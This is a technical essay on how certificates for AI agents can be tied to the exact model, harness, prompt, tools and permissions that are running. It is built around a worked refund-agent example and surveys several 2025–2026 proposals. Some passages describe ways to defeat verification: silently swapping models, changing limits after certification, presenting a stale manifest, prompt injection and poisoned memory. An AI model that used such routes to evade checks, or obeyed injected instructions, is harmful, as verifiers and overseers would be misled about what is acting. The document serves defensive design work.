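# Fingerprinting deployed AI agents and tying certificates to the systems that are running

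## What a certificate for an AI agent claims

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions and tools that let it act, for example by answering a customer, booking a flight or moving money. Companies increasingly let agents act on other companies' systems, and the receiving company has to decide whether to honour a request from a program it knows nothing about. A certificate is meant to help it decide. It is a signed statement that links a public key to claims about the agent, such as that a laboratory tested it, a regulator registered it, or its owner approved it for payments up to some amount.

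Such a claim concerns one particular agent. Software is easy to copy and change, so the agent that presents the certificate may not be the one the laboratory tested. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of the shared systems that agents would need, includes among its open research questions how anyone can verify that a certificate corresponds to the agent they are dealing with.

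### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers (the weights) and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next and can only produce text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompt, processes the model's answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state, in a loop that runs without a person steering each step.

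Several other parts of an agent matter for a certificate. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions. Tools are functions that the model can ask the harness to run, such as a database query, and permissions limit what those tools may do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides memory into the context window (the text the model receives in the current call), a scratchpad for work in progress and a long-term database. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adds two more parts, inference parameters (such as how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and routing rules that determine which model handles which subtask. Routing makes it awkward to write down "the model" of an agent, because there may be several.

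The word "harness" has no settled meaning. Some writers use "scaffold" for what exists before the model runs (the prompt, the tool definitions) and "harness" for the runtime that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the two overlap during a run, because the runtime keeps reassembling and extending the scaffold. A description written beforehand may therefore no longer fit the agent an hour into the run. It is simplest to use "harness" for the software that builds the context, runs the tool calls and decides when to stop, and to count the system prompt, tools and permissions separately.

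Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails, and a permission setting caps each refund at 200 dollars. The shop is the operator, the party that deploys and runs the agent. The verifier is a payment company that wants to see a certificate before it carries out the refunds. The issuer is a testing laboratory that tested the agent on invented complaints, some written to persuade it to exceed the limit. The shop runs two copies of the agent, A and B, to share the load. Both have the same model, code, prompt, tools and permissions.

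The shop could set this up in two ways. In the self-hosted version, it downloads open weights, which a developer has published, and runs them on rented machines, so it controls the disk that holds the weight files. In the hosted version, only the harness runs on those machines. The harness sends each model call over the network to a provider that keeps its weights secret, and the shop knows only the model's name.

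### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one character gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files that share a string. If the laboratory writes down the hash of the refund agent's system prompt on Monday, anyone who has the prompt on Friday can check whether it is the same text. A hash over a listed set of the agent's components is a configuration fingerprint. (What belongs on the list is a question of its own.)

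A key pair is two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

With the private key *sk* the owner can compute a signature over a message *m*, and anyone with the public key *pk* can check it:

σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*)  and  Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = true or false.

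A result of "true" means that the signer held the private key and that the message has not changed since it was signed. Someone could still replay an old signature, so a careful verifier asks for a signature over a random number it has never used before.

A certificate puts these pieces together. The issuer signs a statement that contains somebody else's public key:

certificate = (*pk*, claims, expiry date, issuer's signature over all of these).

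A website certificate links a public key to a domain name, and the browser checks it when opening the page. Certificates for agents can make much more varied claims. Chan and colleagues suggest including the tools an agent can reach, the autonomy its user has granted it and how it handles sensitive information. *AgentDID* (2026) gives a sample credential that lists an overall score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a suite of agent tasks, and separate scores for planning, tool use and other skills. The sample attaches these scores to an identifier, and its only hash covers a data set. A payment company reading it would learn the scores but would need further evidence that the agent now sending requests is the one that was tested.

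Software vendors have signed their programs for decades, and an operating system can check a program's signature because it has the program file. The payment company can't check an agent this way because it has only the messages it receives from a process on somebody else's machine.

### Party, build and instance

A certificate for an AI agent can make claims about the responsible party, the build, or an instance. The responsible party is the person or company that answers for the agent. A build is one exact combination of model, code, instructions, tools and permissions. An instance is one running copy of a build, with its own process, key and memory.

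Many of the schemes now coming into use identify the party behind an agent. Singapore's government is considering a national registry of agents, and Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* quotes the minister of state Jasmin Lau: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Agent Name Service, an open specification that moved to the Linux Foundation in November 2026, ties each agent to a domain name its operator owns. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, a receiving system can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the agent holds the matching key. Each version of an agent also gets its own name, which includes a version number, but that number is a label, and none of the three checks examines the running program.

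Spending limits are often tied to the party as well. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, the human owner signs a certificate listing the agent's capabilities and the most it may spend on its own. The refund agent's 200-dollar limit could be recorded there. But the certificate has no field for the model or the code, so a different program with the same key would have the same limit.

Some proposals certify the agent's build. The certificate in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) binds a public key to the model's provider, name and version, to a manifest with a hash for each tool, and to constraints such as which models the agent may use. In *VET Your Agent* (2025), the agent's ID is the hash of a document that describes the agent's components and how to verify each one, so any edit to the document produces a new ID.

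Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving each instance an identifier with two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to that instance. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to records about the type. Separate identifiers are useful because identical builds can behave differently once they are running. If an attacker hijacks copy B, the payment company wants to block B and keep serving A. Amazon's cloud division has begun to offer something similar. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview that separates agents operating under one shared access role. How narrowly to define an instance is a choice. The 2024 proposal treats an instance as roughly one chat session, so even regenerating a reply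 creates a new one, and copy A of the refund agent would count as hundreds of instances a day.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products, use a fourfold division into model, agent, workload and delegated identity. Their model and agent levels together make up the build, a workload is an instance, and delegated identity leads back to the party. They warn that people who mix these up end up with solutions to the wrong problem, and copies A and B show how that happens. Write the build fingerprint as

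F = H(model, harness, system prompt, tools, permissions).

Every input to F is the same for both copies, so F(A) = F(B), and F cannot show which copy sent a given request, however carefully it is computed. If A and B each have their own key pair, the payment company can tell them apart.

Now suppose that at noon the shop raises copy B's limit to 2,000 dollars. B signs its afternoon requests with the same private key as before, and every signature still verifies, because Verify takes only a public key, a message and a signature, and nothing about the program that made the signature. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. A key proves possession, but not who is operating the agent or whether its code is intact. In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, an executive at Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, compares an agent's key to a hotel room key.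 The hotel knows that the key opened the door, but not who was holding it. He is talking about identifying the customer, but the comparison applies equally to identifying the build.

Putting both B's public key and the fingerprint F into one certificate gives a definite build to check against. But the certificate records what was true when the laboratory signed it, and B's program can change an hour later. One framework already places a hash of the model's parameters in the agent's identity document. Otsuka and colleagues mention it in their survey, yet they conclude that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of identity, such as a token or a certificate, and never the content, such as the weights and the system prompt. That conclusion is too strong as an account of what designers record. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, make a narrower and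 better criticism of the same framework: the hash is inert metadata that an outside issuer vouches for, and a dishonest operator can register a valid identity, build up a good reputation and then swap the model. Showing that the recorded content is what is running is harder than recording it.

### The chain from test to request

For the laboratory's result to bear on a refund request that arrives today, four things have to hold:

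1. The system that the laboratory tested matches the fingerprint in the certificate.
2. That fingerprint matches the process now running.
3. That process, and nothing else, holds the private key.
4. The behaviour of that process still matches what the laboratory observed.

With faulty records, the fingerprint no longer matches the system that was tested. The shop might send the laboratory a cautious system prompt for testing and a looser one for fingerprinting, or the record might be out of date. Published documentation has had a similar problem. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card, which describes the model's testing and risks, since the first release.

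Substituting a different system breaks the match between the fingerprint and the running process. Examples include Copy B, with its 2,000-dollar limit, and a cheaper model running under the same name.

An agent no longer has sole possession of its key once somebody copies it, whether to steal it or to share it for convenience. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6 percent of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. If A and B share a key, the payment company cannot tell which of them asked for a refund and cannot cut off one without the other.

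An agent's behaviour can stop matching its certificate even while the certificate's other claims hold. In a prompt injection attack, a customer's message contains hidden instructions that the model follows. The agent may also drift, which means its behaviour changes while the recorded fingerprint stays the same. When a provider hosts the model, it is hard to tell from outside whether the agent has drifted or the provider has substituted another model. If the fingerprint covers only the model's name, it stays the same when the provider changes the model behind that name, and the shop may not notice any difference in behaviour.

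The 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues instead distinguishes three threats: someone could alter an ID in transit, forge an ID in another's name, or use a genuine ID for their own instances. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures protect against forgery. Misuse of a genuine ID is harder to address. The proposal's requirement that an ID "corresponds to the instance in question" covers both the running process and its possession of the key. These are worth distinguishing because an operator who changes copy B's program makes the certificate wrong about the process, even though copy B still holds the key.

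All of this assumes that the issuer does its job, which is not always a safe assumption. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites. It often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Even a flawless tie between a certificate and a running agent would not make up for such failures by the issuer.

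### Who might deceive the verifier

Whether a check is useful depends on whom it has to stop. Four parties could mislead the payment company, and their opportunities to do so differ between the two versions of the refund agent.

| Possible deceiver | Self-hosted open weights | Hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen key | Can sign refund requests from any program at all | The same |
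| Operator (the shop) | Can change every part of the agent, weights included | Can change the harness, prompt, tools and permissions, and can call a cheaper model than the one in the certificate |
| Model provider | Has no part in the running agent once the shop has the weights | Can serve a different model under the same name, without the shop knowing |
| Owner of the machine | May be able to read the key from memory, copy it, or alter the running process | The same for the harness; the model runs on machines that the provider owns or rents |

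Ordinary security practice is designed mainly to stop outsiders, and against them the shop and the payment company are on the same side. The shop, as the operator, is a more awkward case because it holds the certificate, supplies most of the evidence for it and has everyday reasons to depart from it. It might want to cut its computing bill, or raise its refund limit during the holiday rush without waiting for a new test, and it may not think of this as cheating. A model provider short of capacity may justify substituting another model in much the same way. The shop is then deceived along with the payment company and will vouch for the wrong model in good faith.

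One party can also hold more than one of these roles. If the shop buys its own servers instead of renting them, it is both the operator and the owner of the machine, and it controls the process, the key and any ordinary software that would report on either.

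## Deciding what the fingerprint covers and computing it

The formula for F has five inputs: the model, harness, system prompt, tools and permissions. A hash function takes bytes, so somebody has to decide which files and settings each input includes. If they leave one out, it can change later without changing F.

### From a list of parts to one hash

The laboratory can compute the fingerprint in five steps:

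1. It lists every component that the certificate should cover, with a name and a version for each.
2. It hashes each component that exists as a file, so that component *i* gets h_i = SHA-256(component *i*). Short settings, such as the 200-dollar limit, can go into the list as they are.
3. It writes the names, versions, hashes and settings into one document, the manifest, and follows fixed rules of layout (a canonical form).
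4. It hashes the manifest: F = SHA-256(canonical(manifest)).
5. It puts F into the certificate before signing, and keeps the manifest so that people can later look up what went into F.

Deciding what the fingerprint covers is the only step that calls for judgment, and it is easy to get wrong. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, where an agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a badly configured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. An inventory of the model, the prompt and the tools might well omit such a rule, and in that case repairing the rule would not change the fingerprint.

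The model itself has several components. An open-weight model usually comes as a set of weight files, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and a template that arranges instructions and messages into one input. The software that runs the model also has its own version and settings. Compressing the weights to fit a smaller machine changes the files' hashes, although the model may answer much as before.

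Shadow's *Agent Behavior Certificate (ABOM)*, the release record of a small open-source tool, shows that such a document needs only a few fields. It contains the model names, a hash of each system prompt, a name and hash for each tool and, optionally, a hash of a policy file. The software computes the certificate's identifier last, as a hash of everything else, because a hash cannot cover itself. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the identifier.

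The software fills in the model names and prompts from a recorded run, so a backup model that the agent never called during that run would be missing from the file. The check also ignores fields it does not recognise, so somebody could add a line about a higher refund limit and the check would still pass. The documentation recommends treating the result as an integrity check on inputs the user already trusts. A separate signing option adds proof of who signed the record.

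### Why the manifest needs a canonical form

Here are two ways to write the same entry in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{"tool": "issue_refund", "limit": 200}
{"limit":200,"tool":"issue_refund"}
```

A program that reads either line gets the same tool and the same limit. But the fields are in a different order and the first line has extra spaces, so the two lines are different byte strings with unrelated hashes. If the laboratory's software writes the first line and the payment company's writes the second, the check fails even though nobody has changed the agent.

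A canonical form prevents this by allowing only one way to write each manifest. It sorts the fields, removes optional white space, and fixes how to write numbers (200 or 200.0) and accented letters. It must also mark where each item begins and ends. Otherwise, version 12 of a tool called "refund" and version 2 of a tool called "refund1" would both be written as "refund12".

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* sorts the tools, encodes them in CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, and applies SHA-256. On an Apple M2 computer, this took 5.1 microseconds for ten tools and 51.6 for a hundred. This is fast enough that there is no need to recompute the hash less often to save time.

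A canonical form should remove only differences that don't affect whatever reads the component. A JSON reader skips spaces between fields, so those can be removed before hashing. The system prompt should be hashed with its spacing intact, because a language model receives the spaces as part of its input and an extra one can change what it writes.

Tool descriptions are awkward to fingerprint because the harness uses them as data and also pastes them as text into the model's input. If the pasted text keeps the original field order, two descriptions with the same canonical form, and therefore the same hash, can reach the model as different text. The harness can avoid this by giving the model the canonical version too.

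### What a tree of hashes adds

The laboratory could skip the manifest and compute a single hash over all the files in sequence. This flat hash would show that something had changed, but not what. It would also be slow to update. A model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and the laboratory would have to read all of it again after every edit to the prompt.

A manifest of hashes is already a small tree, with F at the top and one hash per component below. After an edit to the prompt, the laboratory recomputes only the prompt's hash and F. If F differs from the value in the certificate, comparing the old and new manifests line by line shows which component changed.

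A deeper tree, called a Merkle tree, hashes the entries in pairs and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For four entries (with ‖ for joining two strings):

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂),  h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄),  root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

Suppose entry 3 is the refund limit and the certificate contains the root. The shop gives the payment company the limit, h₄ and h₁₂. The payment company hashes the limit to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root. If they match, it has confirmed the limit without seeing the other three entries. With 1,024 entries, the shop would supply ten hashes, whereas with a one-level manifest it would have to hand over the whole list.

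The refund agent has perhaps a dozen components, so the shop would gain little speed from this. It would gain some privacy, but only if each entry also contains a random number. Without it, the payment company could guess a hidden limit by hashing "100", "200", "300" and so on until one matched.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* raises the same privacy concern. In the basic version of its scheme, a verifier must see the full list of tools to recompute the hash, and a company may not want a competitor to learn which tools it uses. The paper proposes using BBS+, a signature scheme that lets an agent reveal only chosen fields of a signed certificate. BBS+ can also prove that a hidden value is above some threshold, which a hash tree alone cannot do. Checking such a proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds for a check in the basic version.

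### A certificate built around the agent's tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* starts from a particular attack. A coding agent has a certificate for two tools, one that generates code and one that tests it. It then picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its key is the same, so its certificate still verifies, although the agent can now do things that nobody approved. The paper calls this silent capability escalation, and its certificate is meant to stop being valid when it happens. For an agent *v* the certificate is

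cert_v = (id_v, id_par(v), pk_v, μ_v, σ_v, κ_v, ρ_v, t_s, t_e, sig).

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| id_v, id_par(v) | Identifiers of the agent and of its parent, the person, organisation or other agent that issued the certificate |
| pk_v | The agent's public key |
| μ_v | The model's provider, name and version |
| σ_v | The skills manifest, with an identifier, version, hash h_i and entry P_i for each tool |
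| κ_v | Limits: how sensitive a credential the agent may use, how many levels of further agents may descend from it, which models it may use and how often it may act |
| ρ_v | How closely a repeated run should reproduce the agent's output (exactly, statistically or with no commitment), and with what settings |
| t_s, t_e | Start and end of validity |
| sig | The issuer's signature |

The fingerprint proper covers only the tools, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* calls it the skills manifest hash. It can be written as

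H_skills = SHA-256(canonical({e_1, …, e_n})),

where each of the agent's *n* tools has an entry e_i made up of its identifier, its version, h_i and P_i. The definition does not explain P_i. It is presumably the tool's permissions, because the paper counts permission scopes among the capabilities that the certificate must cover.

For an open-source tool, h_i is the hash of the source code, because an attacker can replace the code without changing the tool's name or version. For a closed tool, h_i is the hash of its public description, which consists of its name, its version and the format of its inputs and outputs.

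The model is recorded outside this hash, in μ_v. The issuer also signs that field, but it contains only names. In one test, an agent with a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4 ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system caught it because the names differed. In another test, the agent returned output supplied by an attacker, but its certificate was valid and the model name matched, so it passed the name check. Only a later re-run of the declared model revealed the fraud.

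The certificate also has no field for the harness's code or the system prompt. This omission is odd because *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* criticizes a similar gap in *Binding Agent ID*, the scheme by Lin and colleagues. That scheme ties an identity to the agent's program, which stays the same when the agent discovers new tools while running. The criticism is fair, but the list of tools and permissions also stays the same if the shop rewrites its harness to stop enforcing the refund limit. A fingerprint needs to cover both the code and the tools to catch both changes.

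### Memory and conversation

The paper divides the inputs to an agent's decisions into capabilities and runtime context. Capabilities are the model's identity, the tool definitions and the permissions, and a change to any of them should require new approval. Runtime context includes the conversation, the user's instructions, memories and preferences, and changing it does not change the hash.

This division exists only in the harness, which determines what can happen outside the model. The model receives both a tool definition and a customer's complaint as text in a single sequence. A customer might persuade the refund agent to request a bank transfer, but the transfer won't happen if the harness has no tool for it.

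There is a strong practical case for leaving memory out. Suppose the refund agent writes a note about each customer it deals with. If the manifest included those notes, F would change dozens of times a day. The laboratory would have to keep issuing new certificates, or the payment company would get used to mismatches and start ignoring them. Leaving the notes out keeps F stable, so a mismatch is worth investigating. A harness that enforces the limit still refuses any refund above 200 dollars, whatever the notes contain.

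However, the limit applies to each refund, not to the number of refunds. If the agent's memory contains a note that customers who mention a lawyer need no proof of purchase, the agent may approve hundreds of claims that it would have refused in the laboratory. Its tools, permissions and F would be unchanged.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reports that, in a set of recorded attacks on a research assistant made by NVIDIA, planted instructions and similar attacks succeeded in all 2,596 trials run without defences. Some of these attacks inserted false content into a tool's results. To address them, the paper proposes a signed log of interactions, which lets an investigator trace afterwards where the bad content entered but does not stop an attack in progress.

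The safety this division gives depends on the agent's tools. The paper distinguishes bounded tools, such as a web search, from unbounded ones, such as a tool that runs any code the model writes. The refund agent's three tools can look up an order, pay a limited sum or send a message, so an unchanged hash still limits what a poisoned memory could do. For an agent that can run arbitrary code, the hash shows only that it can run code. The code's behavior depends on the prompt, the conversation and the memory, none of which the hash covers.

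*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), by contrast, treats memory as part of an agent's authority. Its inventory records what type of memory the agent has, how long it keeps data and whether anyone logs what it writes. This suggests a sensible compromise in which the manifest covers the memory's settings but not its daily contents. A new note about a customer would then not affect F, but F would change if the shop switched from forgetting each conversation to keeping notes for a year. Documents that the agent consults but cannot edit, such as the shop's refund policy, can go into the manifest like any other file.

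The system prompt is a borderline case. It influences which actions the agent chooses rather than which are possible, so by that standard it is context. But as with the tools, the operator writes it, it seldom changes, and it applies to every conversation. A pilot study by Tuan and Sanyal gives a good reason to include it in the fingerprint. They put 25 faults into agents' system prompts, such as a limit of 30 days where a Vietnamese banking rule sets 10. Automatically generated tests exposed on average between 40 and 57 percent of the faults, depending on the generation method. A hash of the prompt would have changed in all 25 cases and prompted somebody to look, although it would not have shown whether the edit was harmful.

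### Three other lists of components

Ramil and colleagues go furthest into the model. Their "algorithmic fingerprint" is a set of named values rather than a single hash:

Φ_Alg = {weight hash, architecture, fine-tuning hash, configuration snapshot, version tag, issuer, issuer's signature}.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a task. The fingerprint has no separate entries for tools or the system prompt, though an operator could include them in the configuration snapshot. Permissions belong to a separate part of the identity, where a human owner delegates powers to the agent for a fixed period, such as permission to trade up to $50,000 this year.

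Because permissions are separate from the fingerprint, the refund shop could raise its limit for the holidays by signing a new delegation, without changing the fingerprint. But if the laboratory tested the agent with a 200-dollar limit, its result may not hold for a 2,000-dollar limit, and the fingerprint would not show that the limit had changed.

The weight hash that Ramil and colleagues propose cannot by itself reveal that a deployed agent's weights have been swapped. Owners do not hand over their weights again after deployment, so no outsider can recompute the hash on a live agent. The paper's own security proof notes that after a secret swap, the public record still contains the hash of the old weights. In the paper's example, a regulator who permits only version 2.1 would spot an agent secretly running version 3.0, but detecting that swap depends on measurements of the agent's behaviour.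 Without those measurements, the hash is no different from the one in another framework that Ramil and colleagues call inert metadata. They also say the hash cryptographically binds identity to code and removes the need to trust third parties, but their list includes an issuer's signature, so somebody still has to vouch for the values.

The certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose combines a description of what the agent may do with the evidence from testing it:

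C = ⟨permitted envelope, test scenarios, results, verdict, time, signature⟩.

The envelope covers permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and the degree of autonomy. The signature ties the envelope to a hash of the code, the model version and the ontology version, and the certificate is void if any of these three changes. The ontology is a formal description of an industry's concepts and regulations, from which the software generates the tests.

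Including the ontology is useful, and the other proposals don't do it. When a regulator lowers a reporting threshold, the bank's agent stays the same, but the laboratory tested it against the old rule. A fingerprint of the agent alone would not show that. The three items are otherwise coarse. The model appears only as a version, and the prompt is covered only if the operator stores it with the code. The proposal lists the binding as a design requirement, but the pilot did not test it.

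*AgentRiskBOM* has the longest list. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the packages in a program, and Dutta and Moharir extend the idea to what an agent may do. Besides the model's name and version, they record hashes of the prompts, the source and permissions of each tool, the steps that need human approval, and the scope of the agent's credentials. The scope of the credentials is easy to overlook because the refund tool's description can stay the same while the key it uses gains access to another shop's account.

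Dutta and Moharir tested the format on 13 open-source agents. They made up to three random changes to each agent's record, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. Of these changes, 33 were applicable, and software that compared the old and new records classified all 33 correctly. This tests the comparison software more than the agents, since every change edited a field that the software reads. If an operator added a tool without declaring it, the record would not change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the inventory depends on accurate declarations, and they do not offer it as a safety certificate.

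Their format also lets an operator mark a field as unknown, so that companies don't have to reveal confidential prompts. A manifest with unknown fields can still be hashed, so two verifiers can agree on the fingerprint of a manifest that leaves half of the agent undescribed. The payment company therefore needs to read the manifest, or know what the issuer requires in it, before relying on a matching hash.

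### Hosted models and closed tools

A hash can cover only what the person computing it has. The hosted refund agent's weights stay with the provider, so the manifest can record only the provider, the model's name and its version. F therefore stays the same if the provider substitutes a different model under that name and version.

The shop can narrow the gap a little by recording a more specific model name. Some providers offer both a general name, which moves to each new release, and a dated name for one particular release. Recording the dated name makes a routine upgrade visible, because the harness has to request a different name to get the new release. The shop still has to trust the provider to serve the same weights under the dated name each time. A provider could also publish a hash of its secret weights, but the shop couldn't check it without a copy of them.

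Closed tools have the same problem. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* concedes that a provider could change a tool's implementation without changing its public description, and it relies on re-running the agent to catch changes that affect the output. The refund agent, for example, sends emails through an outside company's tool, which is described as taking an address, a subject and a text. The company might start storing a copy of every message or adding advertisements, and the description would still be correct. Re-running the agent would probably miss this too, because the agent would still give the tool the same text.

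Publishing a tool's source code is only of limited help. If the tool runs on somebody else's server, the shop can hash the published code but can't check whether the server runs it. The data behind a tool can also change while its code stays the same, so the shop's order lookup may give new answers after somebody edits the database.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* suggests deliberately imprecise entries that accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, so that each small release doesn't need a new signature. Otherwise, ten tools updated weekly would need about 520 new certificates a year. But an entry that accepts any 2.x release cannot also fix the hash of one release's source code, so the shop would lose the protection against replaced code.

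### The refund agent's manifest

Putting these choices together gives the following manifest for the two versions of the refund agent.

| Component | Self-hosted open weights | Hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the weight files, tokenizer and template | Provider, model name and dated version |
| Software that runs the model | Hash of the program, with its settings | Only the settings that the harness sends with each call |
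| Harness | Hash of the code | The same |
| System prompt | Hash of the exact text | The same |
| Order lookup and refund tools (the shop's own) | Hash of the source code | The same |
| Email tool (outside company) | Hash of the public description | The same |
| Permissions | Refund limit of 200 dollars; scope of each key | The same |
| Memory | Settings only | The same |

The two versions differ only in the first two rows, though the model has more influence on the agent's answers than any other part. The fingerprint doesn't fully cover the self-hosted version either, because of the email tool.

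The next table shows how several later changes affect the fingerprint, assuming someone recomputes it from the parts now in use. The last column gives the skills manifest hash for comparison.

| Change | F for the manifest above | Skills manifest hash in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* |
|---|---|---|
| The shop adds a tool that issues discount codes | Changes | Changes |
| The shop raises the refund limit to 2,000 dollars | Changes | Changes, if P_i contains the limit |
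| Someone adds one space to the system prompt | Changes | Stays the same |
| The agent stores a new note about a customer | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The shop rewrites its order lookup | Changes | Changes, if h_i is a hash of the source code |
| The email company changes its backend | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The shop swaps the weight files (self-hosted) | Changes | Stays the same |
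| The provider swaps the model behind its name (hosted) | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A new hash does not show how much a change matters. The extra space in the prompt probably has no effect on refunds, yet it alters F as completely as the tenfold increase in the limit. The payment company can tell the two changes apart only by looking at the manifests.

Even the rows marked "changes" hold only if the shop computes the fingerprint honestly. When the shop raises copy B's limit at noon, a hash of B's current settings no longer equals the F in the certificate. But the shop still has the morning's manifest on file and could hash that instead to get F.

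## Issuing the certificate and checking it at each request

Neither the laboratory nor the payment company should accept an old manifest. The laboratory can inspect the agent for a week before signing anything, but the payment company has perhaps a tenth of a second to answer a request.

### Issuing a certificate to one copy

Suppose the laboratory has finished its tests and copy B is about to start work. Issuance then takes six steps:

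1. Copy B generates its own key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It sends the laboratory a certificate request with its public key and the claims it wants in the certificate.
3. The laboratory replies with a random number it has never used before. Copy B signs the number together with the request, and the laboratory checks the signature against the public key in the request.
4. The laboratory confirms that the request comes from the shop.
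5. It checks that copy B's fingerprint equals F, the fingerprint of the build it tested.
6. It signs a certificate containing copy B's public key, F, the claims and an expiry date.

Step 3 proves that copy B holds the private key. Public keys aren't secret, so without this step a rival company could submit copy B's public key under its own name. The rival couldn't sign anything without the private key, but its certificate would make copy B's signed requests look like the rival's.

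Copy A goes through the same steps with its own key and gets a certificate with the same F and a different public key.

Step 5 is the weak one. The laboratory can compute F from the copy it tested, without a manifest from the shop, but it also has to find out what copy B is running, on a machine that the shop controls. An inspector could log in and hash the files on the disk, but the process may have loaded different files, and the inspector would be relying on the shop's own operating system to report them correctly. The laboratory could instead use evidence from trusted hardware, but relying on the platform that runs the process is cheaper and more common.

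### Letting the platform vouch for a process

A large operator may start and stop hundreds of agent copies a day, too many for an inspector to attend each start. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards that let a platform identify the programs it runs, called workloads. According to Aembit, which sells identity software, a program called SPIRE issues and manages these identities.

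Under SPIFFE, a workload gets a name made up of its organisation's domain and a path, such as `/agent/refund-b`. Copy B requests its name from an identity service on its own machine, without presenting a password. The service looks up which process is calling and reads facts about it, such as its user account and container, from the operating system or the software that manages the machine. If those facts match a rule an administrator has registered, the service gives copy B a short-lived certificate or token containing its name.

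The name is only as precise as the facts used to build it. One template in SPIRL's vendor documentation, *AWS Web Identity Token*, builds the path from the cloud account number and an environment tag such as "production", so copies A and B would get the same name. A stricter rule could require the program file to have a particular hash, so that a rewritten harness would get no certificate the next time it started. But if the refund limit is in a settings file that the harness reads later, even this rule would not detect the change to copy B at noon.

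Who runs the platform also matters. If the shop runs SPIRE on its own servers and writes the rules, the shop is vouching for itself. If a cloud company runs the platform, the payment company is relying on a party with less reason than the shop to hide a change in the refund limit.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has taken on this job in the preview that separates agents operating under one access role. A role is a set of permissions that several programs can use, so a log that records only the role can't show which program acted. Biometric Update reports that AWS now assigns each workload an identity using information from the service that runs it. Customers can write access rules for a single workload and trace actions to it in the log. The workload can also identify itself to outside services with a SPIFFE certificate or a signed token, so the payment company could tell copy B from copy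 A without being an AWS customer.

The preview covers two services, one for running containers and one, AgentCore, for running agents. AWS's *Understanding agent identities* explains that AgentCore creates an identity automatically when a customer deploys an agent on it. For an agent that runs elsewhere, the customer creates the identity by hand. AWS doesn't run that agent, so the link between identity and program depends on the customer's arrangements.

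AWS presented IAM for Agents at its annual conference in December 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that every agent and sub-agent will get a verifiable identity with its own credentials. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), it was still unclear the day after the announcement how this fits with existing roles. The same article points out that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's permissions, whatever its identity.

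Platform identity works less well on a personal computer. In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) wanted to distinguish an engineer's actions in AWS from those of a coding agent on the engineer's laptop. Detecting the agent on the laptop is fairly easy, because Claude Code, Codex and others leave a session identifier in the settings they pass to the programs they start, and Steele notes that agents generally don't try to hide. He treats proving this to a remote identity service as a separate problem. That problem is harder, because the engineer could set or delete the same identifiers by hand.

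### A proposed certificate format for agents

SPIFFE covers any kind of program. Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, proposes a format specifically for agents. X.509 is the format that website certificates use, and the proposal adds a block of agent data to it. The refund agent's certificate would contain:

- a trust level from 0 to 4 (payments require at least level 3)
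- a list of capabilities, such as `pay` and `send_message`
- the organisation that owns the agent and the platform that manages it
- optionally, how many further levels of agents may descend from it, an address for shutting it down, its class (such as "financial agent") and the hash of a second signing key.

None of these fields holds a fingerprint of the model, the code or the prompt. The draft reserves numbers for attributes called "agentModel" and "agentVersion" but does not define what goes into them. Every field in Copy B's certificate would therefore still be correct after the shop raised its limit, because `pay` covers a refund of 2,000 dollars as well as one of 200.

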